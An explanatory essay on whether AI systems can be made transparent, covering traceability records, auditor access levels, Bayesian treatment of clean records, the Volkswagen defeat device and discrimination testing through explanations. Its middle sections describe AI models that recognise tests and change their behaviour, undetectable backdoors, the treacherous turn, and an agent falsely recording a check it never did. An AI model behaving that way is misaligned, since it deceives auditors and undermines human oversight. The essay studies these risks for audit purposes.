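# Can the data, systems and business models of AI be made transparent, and what do traceability records achieve?

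## What transparency and traceability mean

An artificial intelligence (AI) system is transparent when outsiders with a legitimate interest can find out and check facts about the system and those who run it. These outsiders may be customers, auditors, regulators, researchers, courts or journalists. Traceability is narrower. A system is traceable when records link what it did to how people built it, what they built it from, and why.

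AI makes both hard to achieve. A computer derives the rules of a modern AI system from a mass of examples, instead of programmers writing them one by one. The result is a file of numbers in which no one can simply look up the reason for a decision. Most of these files are also stored on computers controlled by companies, which decide how much anyone else may see.

### The European guidelines of 2019

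A much-cited call for transparency comes from the High-Level Expert Group on AI, 52 experts whom the European Commission appointed in 2018. The group's *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, published in April 2019, sets out seven requirements, of which transparency is the fourth. PANELFIT's *Transparency*, a guidance page from a European research project on data protection, quotes the central sentence, which extends the requirement to "the data, the system and the business models". The Commission's summary adds that traceability mechanisms can help to achieve this, but does not claim that they are enough.

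The group divided the requirement into traceability, explainability and communication. For traceability, it asked developers to document a system's decisions and the datasets and processes behind them, including how they gathered and labelled the data and which algorithms they used, so that someone can later find out why a decision was wrong. Explainability covers both the system's technical workings and the human choices around it, and explanations should be timely and suit the person who receives them. The group conceded that a more explainable system may be less accurate. Communication means that people should know when they are dealing with a machine and what it can and cannot do. The EU has since made it a legal requirement to tell people when they are dealing with a machine, with effect from 2 August 2026 according to the European Commission's *Commission opens consultation on draft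 guidelines for AI transparency obligations* (2026).

In one sentence under explainability, the group says that transparency about business models means an organisation should have explanations available of how far the AI system shapes its decisions, of the system's design choices, and of the reason for deploying it. A bank would have to disclose whether its software decides on loans or only advises a loan officer, what goal the designers gave it, and why the bank wanted it. The bank would not have to disclose its accounts, investors or profit margin, but it would have to explain a design choice made for financial reasons, such as setting the loan cut-off where it earns the most.

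The group also did not ask for everything to be public. Under a separate requirement, accountability, it wrote that auditors must be able to assess algorithms, data and design processes, but that information about business models and intellectual property need not always be openly available. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, use "transparency" more strictly, to mean full public disclosure. They argue that disclosure alone cannot support well-founded trust in the most capable systems, because many of the details are legitimately confidential and take an expert to interpret. They want auditors to read the confidential material and publish conclusions. On the wider definition, that arrangement is itself a form of transparency, so the two sides disagree mostly about the word, and both need someone outside the company who can check.

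### One refused loan

Several related terms have different meanings, which an example can show. Suppose a woman applies to her bank for a loan. The bank's model, which a computer has derived from the records of past borrowers, gives her application a score. The score is below the bank's cut-off, so the bank refuses the loan.

Explainability would give the applicant a reason that she can understand. For example, the bank might tell her that her debts are too high for her income, and that it would have agreed if she had owed 3,000 euros less. The bank's auditor also needs assurance that the stated reason is the one that moved the score, and not a plausible sentence that another program composed afterwards. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, cite a report by NIST, the US standards institute, for the requirement that an explanation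 correctly reflect the reason for the output. One reason is of little use to a regulator, but a few thousand might show that the bank rejects applicants in one district for debts that it accepts in another.

Now suppose the reason is accurate but the debt figure is wrong, because she paid off the debt in March. Traceability will reveal this error, while an explanation of the model will not, since the model handled the figure correctly. A record that links the refusal to the exact inputs, the credit agency file the bank took them from, and the version of the model then in use gives her grounds for a correction. With the same record, the auditor can run the same inputs through the same version and check whether the score matches, and the regulator can ask the bank how many other applicants it scored from the outdated file.

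A bank can have all of this and still be impossible to audit, for example if only its own engineers can open its records or if it deletes them after thirty days. Auditability means that a qualified outsider can examine the records, the system and the bank's claims about them, and reach an independent conclusion. The applicant's only direct benefit is knowing that someone other than the bank has looked, while the regulator gets a report it can rely on without repeating the work.

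*Accountability Capture* (Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues, 2025) follows the political scientist Mark Bovens in defining accountability as a relationship in which an actor owes an account to a forum, and the forum can investigate and respond. For the applicant, this means that somebody at the bank has to answer her complaint and, if the figure was wrong, decide again. The auditor has a board that must reply to the findings, and the regulator can impose a penalty. Good records make all this easier, but keeping them, even for every decision, does not oblige a bank to answer to anyone.

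The three of them need different information. Chappidi and colleagues say information serves accountability when it is relevant to the relationship in question, accurate, proportionate, and comprehensible to whoever receives it. The model's full file would satisfy the auditor but be useless to the applicant.

### Records with a purpose attached

In *Outlining Traceability* (2021), the computer scientist Joshua Kroll argues that traceability means establishing how people created a system and for what purpose, as well as how it worked, in a way that explains why it behaves as it does. This requires more than a chain of technical records. Kroll examined how AI principles and policy documents from around the world use the term, worked out what they require of software, and found gaps between those requirements and the available tools.

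In the loan case, the trail therefore extends beyond the training data to the memo in which a credit committee chose the cut-off, perhaps to keep defaults under two per cent, and to the name of the person who judged the model fit for that use. Without the memo, an auditor could confirm that the model worked as designed but could not tell whether the refusal was a fault or a policy. Kroll's definition also covers all three objects of the 2019 guidelines, since design choices and the reason for deployment are what the expert group meant by the business model.

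Three years earlier, in *The Fallacy of Inscrutability* (2018), Kroll had argued that policy should require disclosure of the assumptions and choices behind a system, rather than an explanation for each thing it does. The woman who was refused a loan might disagree, because she wants to know about the one decision she has to contest. But a regulator looking for an error that affected everyone would find it in the bank's assumptions.

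Traceability in engineering included purpose before anyone applied the idea to AI. *From Traceability to Justifiability* (2026), a paper on software that AI agents help to write, collects the standard definitions. The international standard for software life cycles defines traceability as the degree to which one can establish a relationship between items such as a requirement and the test that verifies it. A technical report on configuration management extends this to the degree to which each element of a product "establishes its reason for existing". NIST asks that security-relevant actions be traceable to the entity on whose behalf they are taken. The paper cautions that a record doesn't show whether the reason it gives is a good one. This applies to Kroll's version too, so the credit committee's memo would prove only that the committee wrote down a purpose.

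Chappidi and colleagues distinguish records *from* a system, which describe what it did, from records *about* it, which describe how people commissioned, built and monitored it. Software can produce most of the first kind automatically. But a person usually has to enter the reasons, and software can't recover a reason that nobody wrote down. The researchers also surveyed 100 practitioners and found evidence of employees resisting record-keeping imposed by their organisations. The link to purpose, which does the most to make a trail intelligible, is therefore the part most likely to be missing or to have been written after the event.

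### Systems, logs and access

A *model* is a program whose behaviour depends on a set of numbers called *weights*. In *training*, a computer repeatedly adjusts the weights until the model's outputs fit a collection of examples, the *training data*. A large language model, the kind behind chatbots, has billions of weights and learns from a large part of the public internet. Someone who has the weights can run the model but cannot read the training data from them. The *system* is the model together with everything around it, such as standing instructions, filters and, in the bank's case, the cut-off.

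The *operator* is the company or body that runs the system and controls what outsiders may see of it. Most operators of leading models keep the weights private and offer an *interface*, often called an API (application programming interface), through which other people's programs send text and receive text back. An *investigator* here is anyone outside the operator who tries to establish the facts.

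An *agent* is a model that works through a task in many steps, with access to tools such as a web browser, a mailbox or a payment system. If the bank replaced its scoring model with an agent that reads the applicant's statements, queries the credit agency and writes the letter of refusal, there would be much more to record. A *log* is a time-ordered record of a system's inputs, actions and outputs, made while it runs. The log of a single run of a language model is a *transcript*. It contains the messages, each use of a tool and, if the operator keeps it, the *chain of thought*, which is the reasoning the model writes out before it answers or acts. Brundage and colleagues note that this reasoning can reveal capabilities and risks that final answers do not. However, the reasoning is also text generated by the model, and it may not match the computation that produced the answer.

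For agents, traceability means being able to reconstruct how an action came about. *Security, Privacy, and Ethical Risks in OpenClaw* (2026), a study of an agent program that can handle its user's files and messages, lists what this requires: the inputs, intermediate decisions, memory use and tool calls. If the bank's agent sends a wrong letter, the record should show which step introduced the mistake. Recent guidance for agents distinguishes traceability from related properties. The companion report to the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) lists traceable identity, auditability and legibility as three separate principles among its ten. While a log covers a run, a *provenance record* covers a dataset, a model or an output, showing where it came from and what people or programs did to it.

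How much of this an investigator can use depends on their access. Casper and colleagues supply the usual terms. With *black-box* access, the investigator can only send inputs and study the outputs. With *white-box* access, they can also examine the model's weights and its internal activity as it computes, and train it further, which can bring out dormant harmful abilities. *Outside-the-box* access covers material surrounding the model, such as documents, source code, training data and the results of the developer's own tests. Brundage and colleagues would add board minutes, interviews with staff, signed statements by management, and accounts of how much computing power went into each training run.

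These kinds of access are separate, and having one does not give an auditor the others. In the classification by Casper and colleagues, an auditor who has all of a model's weights still cannot evaluate its training data or use its source code, and one who has read all the documents still has not queried the system. The terms are also used inconsistently. Brundage and colleagues, by contrast, count training data as part of white-box access. The meaning of "grey-box" varies even more, so readers learn very little from an audit that describes its access only by that term. Casper and colleagues use it for a partial view of the internals, while Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026), in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, use it for access to a system's logs and instructions but none of the model's weights.

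The same paper describes an imaginary case similar to the bank's. A financial advice firm uses an agent built on another company's model. Over some weeks the agent steers clients towards a fraudulent product, and it eventually triggers a transaction that no one authorised. The firm can compare its logs with its instructions and stored documents, and can replay the parts it controls, but it cannot look inside the model. The model's provider can look inside it and test whether someone planted bad examples in the training data, but the provider has an obvious interest in what the investigation finds. The regulator sees only the harmful outputs and has to reason from a stand-in model built to imitate the real one, and Dehghantanha and Homayoun place much less confidence in its conclusion.

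That is one reason for wanting evidence that does not rest on anybody's word, and most schemes for it use two devices from cryptography. A *hash* is a short fingerprint that a program computes from a file. The common function SHA-256 turns any file, from one word to the weights of a large model, into 64 characters. Here are the first sixteen for two words that differ in a single letter:

```
hello   2cf24dba5fb0a30e...
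Hello   185f8db32271fe25...
```

An auditor who recorded the hash of the bank's model file in March can compute it again in September to check whether the file has changed at all. The hash does not reveal the file's contents, so the bank can share it while keeping the model secret.

A *digital signature* adds the signer's identity. The bank holds a secret number, its private key, and publishes a matching public key. It uses the private key to compute a signature from a file's hash, and anyone with the public key can confirm that the holder of the private key signed exactly that file. Dehghantanha and Homayoun include hashing and signing the weights and datasets among the steps for preserving evidence after an incident, though only for an investigator with white-box access. A regulator who sees only outputs has no weights to hash. The check also doesn't test whether a signed statement is true,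 so it will succeed even if the bank signs a false one.

### Two possible deceivers

The argument that transparency is impossible rests on deception, which here means causing an investigator to believe something false, whether by a statement, by selective disclosure or by behaving differently under test. The definition does not require intent to deceive, or even a mind, because the deceiver could be the operator or the model.

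An operator can deceive an auditor in ways familiar from other industries. The bank might show its auditor a version of the model that it no longer uses, or leave an embarrassing dataset out of the inventory. Brundage and colleagues grade audits partly by how well they would withstand such deception. They define four levels of assurance and judge the upper two not yet feasible. At the highest level, auditors could rule out material deception by the company, and the main difficulty is confirming that the company has left out nothing relevant.

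Suspecting a model itself of deceiving an auditor is stranger. The scoring formula in the first version of the loan example computes the same score whoever is watching. However, *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, AAP's press release for a survey of the evidence led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, reports that some language models can now distinguish a test from real use and alter their behaviour accordingly. The operator of such a model may not know that it does this. Roughly, the model is the deceiver if its behaviour under test would surprise the engineers as much as the auditor. If the bank's engineers had programmed the system to be lenient whenever an auditor's test files came in, the deceiver would be the bank.

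The distinction matters because operators and models require different defences. Against an operator, it helps if a third party holds copies of the records and investigators can question employees in private. These measures are of little use against a model, which requires logs it cannot edit and a comparison of its behaviour in tests and in ordinary use. Both problems can also arise in a single document. Suppose the bank's agent writes in its notes that it verified the applicant's income when it did not, and the bank passes the notes to the auditor in good faith. The auditor would be misled, and interviewing everyone at the bank would not identify anyone who had lied.

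## The argument that transparency is impossible

Since an operator or a model may mislead investigators, it is tempting to conclude that no investigation can make AI transparent. The argument runs as follows:

1. An AI system or its operator can deceive investigators.
2. Investigators depend on what the system or its operator shows them.
3. A successful deception looks the same as honesty.
4. Transparency requires investigators to rule deception out.

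Therefore, transparency is impossible.

Suppose a bank gives its auditor a file of loan decisions. An honest bank and a dishonest bank with a good forger could both hand over such a file. If transparency means certainty, the file does not provide it, because an auditor who has nothing else cannot tell which kind of bank she is dealing with.

The argument's weak point is the word "successful", which makes the third premise true by definition. A deception that didn't look like honesty would not have succeeded, so the premise doesn't show how often deceptions succeed. The conclusion follows only if they always do, or if an investigator must treat the mere possibility of success as ruling out transparency.

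### Deception and complexity

This argument is often made alongside a different one, that advanced AI systems exceed human understanding, so nobody could know the truth about them even if everyone involved were honest. *The AI-Fraud Diamond* (2025), a paper on auditing AI for fraud, combines the two. It argues that auditors detect fraud by identifying intent, and that a complex, opaque system makes intent nearly impossible to identify. Complexity does make deception easier to hide.

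Still, either problem can occur without the other. The bank's scoring formula might fit on one page, and the bank could show the auditor a false one. An honest bank might hand over a model with billions of weights, along with every document it has, and the auditor might still not understand how the model works. Better tools for interpreting models would help with the honest bank, but to check the dishonest one, the auditor needs evidence that the bank didn't supply.

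### Yampolskiy's case

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, uses both arguments. In *On monitorability of AI* (2024), he argues that nobody can monitor advanced AI well enough to predict some of its capabilities before they appear. He defines the monitorability of a system A as a function M(A): I → P(U), where I is the set of inputs the system might receive, U is the set of advanced capabilities it might display, and P(U) is the set of all subsets of U. This means that a monitor who knows the input should be able to name in advance the exact combination of advanced capabilities that will result. Yampolskiy counts monitorability as high only if the monitor can do this accurately for every input.

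Much of his case rests on complexity. He argues that people react too slowly to supervise a fast system, that new abilities emerge which the designers neither planned nor tested for, and that some computations have no shortcut, so the only way to learn what the system will do is to run it. He concludes that even the designers do not know what their product can do. If so, an operator's honesty is of limited use to an auditor, because the operator can't disclose what it doesn't know.

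Yampolskiy also discusses deception, including the "treacherous turn", the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for when a system cooperates until it is powerful enough to stop. Such a system would build up a long history of good conduct, so an investigator would learn little more from ten clean years than from one. Yampolskiy also describes an observer effect, in which investigating a system may spoil the evidence if the system can recognise a test.

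His best support for the third premise is a mathematical result published in 2022 by the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues. They showed that a malicious trainer can plant a backdoor in a classifier, such as a model that accepts or refuses loans. Anyone with a secret key can then reverse a decision by changing the application very slightly. Without the key, no efficient program can find an input on which the tampered model and an honestly trained one differ. In the stronger version of the result, even full access to the model's code does not help. A trainer who controls the random numbers used in training can do this with a prescribed method and prescribed data, so a complete and truthful record of both would not expose the backdoor. An investigator could supply the random numbers herself, but only before training begins.

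Yampolskiy doubts that better monitors would solve the problem. He writes that more capable agents can monitor less capable ones, but not the other way round. A monitor capable enough to follow an advanced AI would also be hard to understand, and someone would have to monitor it too.

The argument is strong, but it is mainly about prediction. The bank's auditor wants to know what the model did in March and which data it used, and those questions can have answers even if nobody can predict what the model will do next year. The definition is also very strict, since one unforeseen capability on one input is enough to fail it.

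Yampolskiy himself includes a full log of a system's thoughts and actions since its creation among his partial remedies. He quotes the researcher Alexey Turchin, who argues that the log should start early because a system cannot hide its thoughts before it has decided to, so the decision would be visible. Turchin adds that this works only if the thoughts are readable, which they mostly are not in current neural networks. Yampolskiy also quotes a more practical argument. If investigators can restore a system to an earlier state exactly, they can examine it months later with better tools, so a deceptive system would have to defeat methods that did not exist at the time of the deception.

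### Kroll's reply

In *The Fallacy of Inscrutability*, Kroll rejects the idea that some systems are inscrutable by nature. He calls it a category error because it treats a fact about the people who control a system as a fact about the system. Someone decided that the system was fit for a purpose and had reasons for thinking so. If outsiders can't learn those reasons, it is because the operator has the power to withhold them.

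Kroll distinguishes two ways to understand a system, borrowing the terms from logic. *Intensional* understanding comes from the design, which covers what the system is for, which alternatives the designers rejected, and how they checked that it met its requirements. *Extensional* understanding comes from inputs, outputs and outcomes. His example is COMPAS, a program that rates how likely an arrested person is to be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica did not need to know how the program worked to find from its results that it wrongly rated black arrestees as high-risk nearly twice as often as white ones.

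Kroll also rejects complexity as an excuse. Aircraft systems are complex but still come with robust guarantees, because their makers design them to allow checking. Computers are deterministic, so operators can build systems whose results others can reproduce, even when those systems use randomness. Kroll considers it malpractice for an operator to put an inadequately understood system to important use.

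This works well against the argument from complexity, at least for a system built for one task. It is less convincing for general-purpose language models, whose developers keep discovering abilities after training. Kroll could answer that releasing such a model is also a decision, and that outsiders can demand the reasons for it. They would then know whom to hold responsible, but not what the model will do.

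Kroll's reply is weaker against deception. If opacity comes from the operator's power, the operator is also well placed to forge the design documents. Outcomes are harder to forge because they happen to other people, and an investigator can sometimes collect data on them without asking the operator. But Kroll concedes that an audit can never be guaranteed to uncover a system's whole mechanism.

### The value of a clean record

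A short calculation helps here. Let *p* be the chance, before any investigation, that a system is sound, meaning free of the fault the investigator is looking for. Let *q* be the chance that an unsound system produces the same clean record as a sound one. Assume for the moment that a sound system always produces a clean record. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, then gives:

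P(sound | clean record) = p / (p + (1 − p)q)

In a hypothetical group of a hundred banks, seventy have sound systems, so *p* is 0.7. If every unsound bank can fake a clean record, *q* is 1. All hundred banks then look clean, so the auditor learns nothing from the records and still believes that any one bank is sound with probability 0.70. But if only one unsound bank in ten can do so, *q* is 0.1. Seventy-three banks then look clean, and seventy of those are sound, so her confidence in a bank that looks clean rises to 0.96. The table also includes a more suspicious auditor, who starts at 0.3.

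| Chance that an unsound system looks clean (q) | Confidence after a clean record, starting from 0.7 | Confidence after a clean record, starting from 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| 0.5 | 0.82 | 0.46 |
| 0.1 | 0.96 | 0.81 |
| 0.01 | 0.996 | 0.98 |

The ability to deceive means only that *q* is greater than zero, and the evidence is worthless only when *q* is 1. A log or provenance record is therefore useful to the extent that it lowers *q* by making a false account harder to construct.

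Combining several checks can further lower the chance that an unsound system passes. If the system has a 0.3 chance of passing each of two independent checks, it has a 0.09 chance of passing both. But if the same trick defeats both checks, they are not independent, and the second adds nothing, however often the auditor repeats it.

In practice, sound systems sometimes fail tests too. If a sound system produces a clean record only 80 per cent of the time, with *p* still at 0.7 and *q* at 0.1, a clean record remains good evidence, giving 0.95 confidence that the system is sound. But a bad record still leaves a 34 per cent chance that the system is sound. An investigator who finds something wrong may therefore need much more evidence to prove a fault, let alone a deception.

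### The Volkswagen case

The Volkswagen emissions scandal tests the second premise, that investigators depend on what they are shown. In 2006 the company's engineers began work on a diesel engine for the American market, where the limits on nitrogen oxides were about to tighten. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion*, they realised they could not meet the limits with an engine enough customers would want, so they wrote software to cheat on the emissions test.

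In the official test, the car stays in place on rollers while its wheels turn, and the driver follows a published sequence of speeds. *How They Did It*, an analysis of the software by Contag, Li and colleagues, describes the main American sequence, which takes about 31 minutes and covers 11 miles. Publishing the sequence makes the test fair and repeatable, but it also lets manufacturers know exactly what to look for. The violation notice from the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), quoted in Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests*, lists what the software sensed: steering wheel position, speed, how long the engine had been running and air pressure. When these matched a test, the car ran its emissions controls in full. On the road it cut them back and emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount.

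Once cars were on sale, manufacturers tested their own under a federal programme, and the EPA tested a few dozen a year in its laboratory. Yacobucci (2015), in *EPA's In-Use Emissions Testing and Volkswagen's "Defeat Devices"*, a briefing for the US Congress, reports that neither check indicated a problem. For a car with this software, the laboratory test had a *q* close to 1.

The exposure came from outside, after the International Council on Clean Transportation, a research organisation, commissioned engineers at West Virginia University to measure the exhaust of three diesel cars as they drove. Slides from the university's emissions centre, CAFEE (2019), list the cars as a Volkswagen Jetta, a Volkswagen Passat and a BMW X5. According to the slides, the award was about $69,000, a little over a third of the proposed budget, and serendipity played a major role.

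For *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (2014), Thompson, Carder and colleagues fitted portable instruments to the cars and drove them on five routes in California, through city traffic, along highways and up and down a mountain road. The Jetta exceeded the limit for nitrogen oxides by a factor of 15 to 35, and the Passat by a factor of 5 to 20. On the rollers at the state's test laboratory, the same two cars emitted 0.022 and 0.016 grams per kilometre, roughly half the limit or less. The laboratory ran the test twice on one car and three times on the other. More repetitions would not have revealed the higher emissions, because the software would have recognised each test.

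The researchers did not accuse anyone, and they noted that their conclusions applied only to the three cars. Road tests could measure emissions but could not identify their cause, so a high reading did not prove cheating. Even the BMW, which mostly stayed within the limit, exceeded it about tenfold on the mountain road.

The regulators still depended on Volkswagen to tell them the reason, and Volkswagen misled them. The Justice Department says that, over more than 18 months, employees supplied test results and presentations that pointed to innocent mechanical faults. The company had also made the software better at recognising a test, and it distributed the change as an update that would supposedly reduce emissions problems. Employees destroyed documents. Meanwhile, the regulators ran their own tests and asked increasingly specific questions. Volkswagen had admitted that the software existed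 by the time the EPA issued its notice in September 2015.

EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* reports that a second notice, in November 2015, covered larger engines from model years 2014 to 2016. Seventeen days later, Volkswagen officials told the agency that the device had been in all of the company's American cars with those engines since 2009. Volkswagen pleaded guilty to three felony counts in March 2017, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Volkswagen AG Sentenced in Connection with Conspiracy to Cheat U.S. Emissions Tests*. The settlement required the company to test its cars on the road with the same type of equipment used to detect its cheating.

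Contag and colleagues later judged it nearly impossible to discover a defeat device through black-box testing, so they read the engine software itself. Some of the technical documents they needed came from websites for enthusiasts who modify their cars. The researchers built a program that searches engine software for the device, ran it on 926 versions, and found potential defeat devices in 406. They also identified a simpler one, based on a timer, in the Fiat 500X.

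So the second premise is not always true. Volkswagen controlled the software, the documents and the explanations, but not the exhaust, and it could not keep everyone from reading the code. A deceiver has to make every source of evidence consistent, because a single contradiction may be all an investigator needs.

However, the case is only partly reassuring. The cars had been on sale since model year 2009, so the deception worked for about five years, and luck helped to end it. It is famous because it failed, and nobody can count the similar deceptions that are still working. Yampolskiy quotes two AI researchers who use the case to warn that future AI systems might switch strategies when someone monitors them. Testing AI also differs from testing cars, because anyone can rent a car and drive it away, but someone who queries a model through an interface receives only what the operator's computers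 send back.

### Where the numbers could come from

An investigator can base *p* on history. Yacobucci lists earlier cases in which the EPA accused manufacturers of installing defeat devices: Volkswagen itself and Chrysler in 1973, General Motors in 1995 and seven makers of heavy-duty engines in 1998. Honda and Ford also settled in 1998. A regulator in 2013 therefore had good reason not to set *p* close to 1. Such a list omits companies that were never caught, so it makes an industry look more honest than it is. AI developers have no comparable record yet, so estimating *p* for them involves more guesswork. Penalties also affect *p*, since heavy fines give a company a reason not to cheat even when the test is easy to fool.

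To estimate *q*, someone other than the auditor could plant known faults in a set of models, mix in some sound models, and count how many faults the auditor misses. If she catches all of thirty planted faults, her miss rate is below about one in ten, with 95 per cent confidence. The result holds only for faults like the planted ones.

The assurance levels of Brundage and colleagues can be read as rough estimates of *q* for a deceitful company. At the lowest level, auditors spend a few weeks and largely take the company's statements at face value, so the researchers expect them to miss any intentional concealment. At the second, auditors work for months and should find sloppiness and cherry-picked results, but not sophisticated fraud or a secret training run. At the third, they should catch most concealment. The fourth adds surprise inspections, rewards for whistleblowers, and teams whose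 attacks on the verification methods amount to measuring *q* directly. In January 2026 the researchers thought the top two levels might be ready during 2027 if significant investment began soon.

One objection, based on Yampolskiy's claim about unequal capability, is that investigators cannot estimate *q* for a system more capable than they are, because they can plant only the faults they can think of. Such a system might hide things in ways that no trial included. The true *q* could then be far higher than the measured one, and the investigators could not tell.

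This objection is serious, but it proves less than it seems to. Investigators only need an upper bound on *q*. An auditor who starts at 0.7 and wants to reach 0.95 needs to know that *q* is below about 0.12. One who starts at 0.3 needs it to be below about 0.02, which is much harder to show. Superior ability also doesn't always make concealment possible. Someone who could never factor a large number can still check proposed factors by multiplying them. The West Virginia engineers did not need to outwit Volkswagen's engineers, because they measured something the software could not disguise on the road.

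The objection still applies to evidence that the model can shape, such as its answers and written reasoning. If a model may recognise any test its investigators devise, they have no sound basis for an upper limit on *q*, and a clean result should change their minds very little. They would do better to look for evidence outside the model's control, such as how much computing power the operator used or who approved the release. That evidence can't show what the model would do in a new situation, and on that point Yampolskiy's pessimism is justified.

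### What auditors and courts accept

The fourth premise, that transparency requires ruling deception out, sets a standard that other fields do not use. Financial auditors, for example, have long dealt with dishonest clients. Under *AS 1000* (2024), a standard from the US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, an auditor must obtain "reasonable assurance" that accounts contain no material misstatement, whether through error or fraud. The standard describes this as "not absolute assurance, but a high level of assurance". Audit risk, which is closely related to *q*, is the risk of giving the wrong opinion on misstated accounts. The auditor obtains reasonable assurance by reducing this risk to an appropriately low level.

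Under the standard, auditors should also assume neither that managers are honest nor that they are dishonest, and should not settle for evidence that is less than persuasive. Under the PCAOB's older *Auditing Standard 14*, they should corroborate what managers say about significant unusual transactions. Volkswagen's explanations to the regulators needed this kind of corroboration. An auditor who cannot get enough evidence must decline to give an opinion or withdraw. This option matters for AI because an auditor who says openly that she could not establish the facts has at least not certified a deception.

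Courts also make decisions without certainty. In the United States, a criminal conviction requires proof beyond reasonable doubt, while most civil claims succeed if they are more likely true than not. Volkswagen paid billions of dollars while some of the claims against it were still formally unproven. In its announcement, the Justice Department said that the claims in the civil settlements remained allegations except where the company had admitted them, and that the six Volkswagen employees under indictment were presumed innocent until proven guilty.

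If the stakes are higher for AI, as a defender of the argument could say, that is a reason to demand a lower *q*, more independent evidence, or a delay in using the system. It doesn't make certainty the test of transparency, because company accounts and car exhausts could never be transparent by that test either. An auditor who is 96 per cent sure of a loan model has done well, but the same figure would be alarming for a system that could cause a catastrophe. Brundage and colleagues similarly expect a very sceptical party to refuse to rely even on their third level when the stakes are very high.

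Three of the premises raise empirical questions. Operators can deceive, as Volkswagen did, and experiments with language models bear on whether models can. How much investigators depend on what they are shown varies by system, according to what they can measure or obtain themselves. The third premise becomes empirical when it is restated as a claim about how often deceptions succeed, which has to be worked out separately for each kind of check. The fourth premise is a choice about how much doubt to tolerate, and the people who would bear the harm may reasonably choose differently from the people who run the system.

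## What an operator can hide behind an interface

Most people who want to check an AI system can reach it only through an interface. They enter some details and get back a decision, sometimes with a reason. Facebook, for example, has a button marked "Why am I seeing this ad?", and some laws require companies to explain automated decisions to the people affected. An operator can deceive someone who sees only the interface just by giving a plausible reason.

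In *The Bouncer Problem*, the French computer scientists Le Merrer and Trédan (2019) compare such an operator to a nightclub bouncer who turns people away because of the colour of their skin. This is illegal, so he blames their shoes. A woman he refuses, supposedly for wearing white shoes, can check that her shoes are white, but not that he refuses everyone in white shoes. Le Merrer and Trédan worked out what she could learn by asking him again, or by finding out what he told others in the queue.

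### What one refusal can show, and what two can

Le Merrer and Trédan call the facts that a system uses about a person its *features*, and divide them into two groups. Forbidden features are those the operator doesn't want to admit using, perhaps because the law bans them or because they are a trade secret. All the others are legitimate. A system is legitimate if changing someone's forbidden features, and nothing else, never changes the decision. If C is the decision, l a person's legitimate features, and f and f′ any two sets of forbidden ones, this means:

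C(l, f) = C(l, f′) for all l, f and f′

If age is forbidden, the bank must give a 62-year-old the same answer as a 30-year-old with the same income and debts.

The researchers deliberately make lying difficult by requiring the operator to explain every decision. Each explanation must fit both the applicant's real details and the answer she received. Even so, a single explanation can never expose a lie. Some legitimate system would have made the same decision about the same person, so an applicant with one refusal letter cannot tell whether the reason in it is the real one.

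A second case may expose the lie. If the bouncer refuses one person for her white shoes and then admits someone else in white shoes, the shoes were not the reason. Le Merrer and Trédan call two cases an *incoherent pair* if they are alike in every legitimate feature but receive different decisions. They prove that every system that uses a forbidden feature has at least one such pair. If a system had none, everyone with the same legitimate features would get the same decision whatever their forbidden features, so the system would not be using the forbidden features.

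An incoherent pair therefore proves that the system uses a forbidden feature. An investigator who tried every combination of features would be certain to find any such pair, but real systems have far too many combinations to try. If she tries some of them and finds no incoherent pair, she has proved little. This is a problem because most people who test a system want to know that it does not discriminate.

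The proof also has conditions that are hard to meet in practice. The investigator must know all the legitimate features to hold them equal. One study that the researchers cite found up to 893 features in Facebook's ad targeting, and operators seldom publish a complete list. Without one, an operator can always reply that the two people differed in some respect the investigator overlooked. The test also requires decisions that exclude each other, such as yes and no, so it doesn't work for recommendations, where showing one item doesn't rule out another. It also misses legitimate features used as stand-ins for illegitimate ones. If postcode counted as legitimate, a bank could turn down certain postcodes to avoid an ethnic group without producing any incoherent pairs.

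### How many pairs an investigator needs

To see how rare incoherent pairs are, Le Merrer and Trédan trained 30 small neural networks on German Credit, a public dataset of 1,000 bank customers labelled as good or bad risks. They treated four of its 24 features as forbidden: employment, sex and marital status (which the dataset combines), age, and being a foreigner. The networks classified about 77 per cent of customers correctly.

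The researchers set aside 50 customers. They gave each one the forbidden features of the other 49 in turn, kept everything else the same, and counted how often a network's decision changed. Swapping a single feature changed between 0.27 and 2.27 per cent of decisions, and swapping all four changed 4.25 per cent.

From such a rate, one can work out how many pairs an investigator has to try. If 4.25 per cent of pairs are incoherent, the chance that *n* random pairs all miss is (1 − 0.0425)^n. For 99 per cent confidence, this must be no more than 0.01:

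(1 − 0.0425)^n ≤ 0.01, so n ≥ ln 0.01 / ln 0.9575 ≈ 106.04

She therefore needs 107 pairs. The preprint gives 160 for the same level of confidence, as does the version that Le Merrer and Trédan (2020) published in *Nature Machine Intelligence*. But 160 is the correct number for 99.9 per cent confidence. The other published counts are also correct for 99.9 per cent, except that those for age and employment are swapped. The table gives the recalculated numbers.

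| Forbidden feature swapped | Verdicts that changed | Pairs for 99% confidence | Pairs for 99.9% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex and marital status | 0.27% | 1,704 | 2,555 |
| Age | 1.40% | 327 | 490 |
| Employment | 1.86% | 246 | 368 |
| Being a foreigner | 2.27% | 201 | 301 |
| All four | 4.25% | 107 | 160 |

"Confidence" here means only that a system with this rate of incoherent pairs would rarely escape detection. An investigator doesn't know the rate in advance, and it varied widely between the 30 networks, with a standard deviation of 3.13 percentage points when all four features were swapped. For a network whose rate was one standard deviation below the average, the investigator would need 409 pairs.

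Le Merrer and Trédan conclude that a person acting alone has little chance of catching the operator. That seems right, since testing 107 pairs could take more than 200 loan applications, and an operator can block anyone who sends too many. These obstacles are much smaller for a regulator with a computer program and the legal power to demand answers. Le Merrer and Trédan are also more cautious in the journal version than in the preprint. They concede that there may be more efficient ways to search, and they now call the result about single explanations an observation instead of an impossibility result.

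Cruder profiles can work better. In another trial, the researchers picked one forbidden feature at random and gave it a random value, such as any age from 18 to 100. This changed 8.09 per cent of verdicts, nearly twice as many as the realistic swap of all four features. But an operator may recognise such profiles as artificial.
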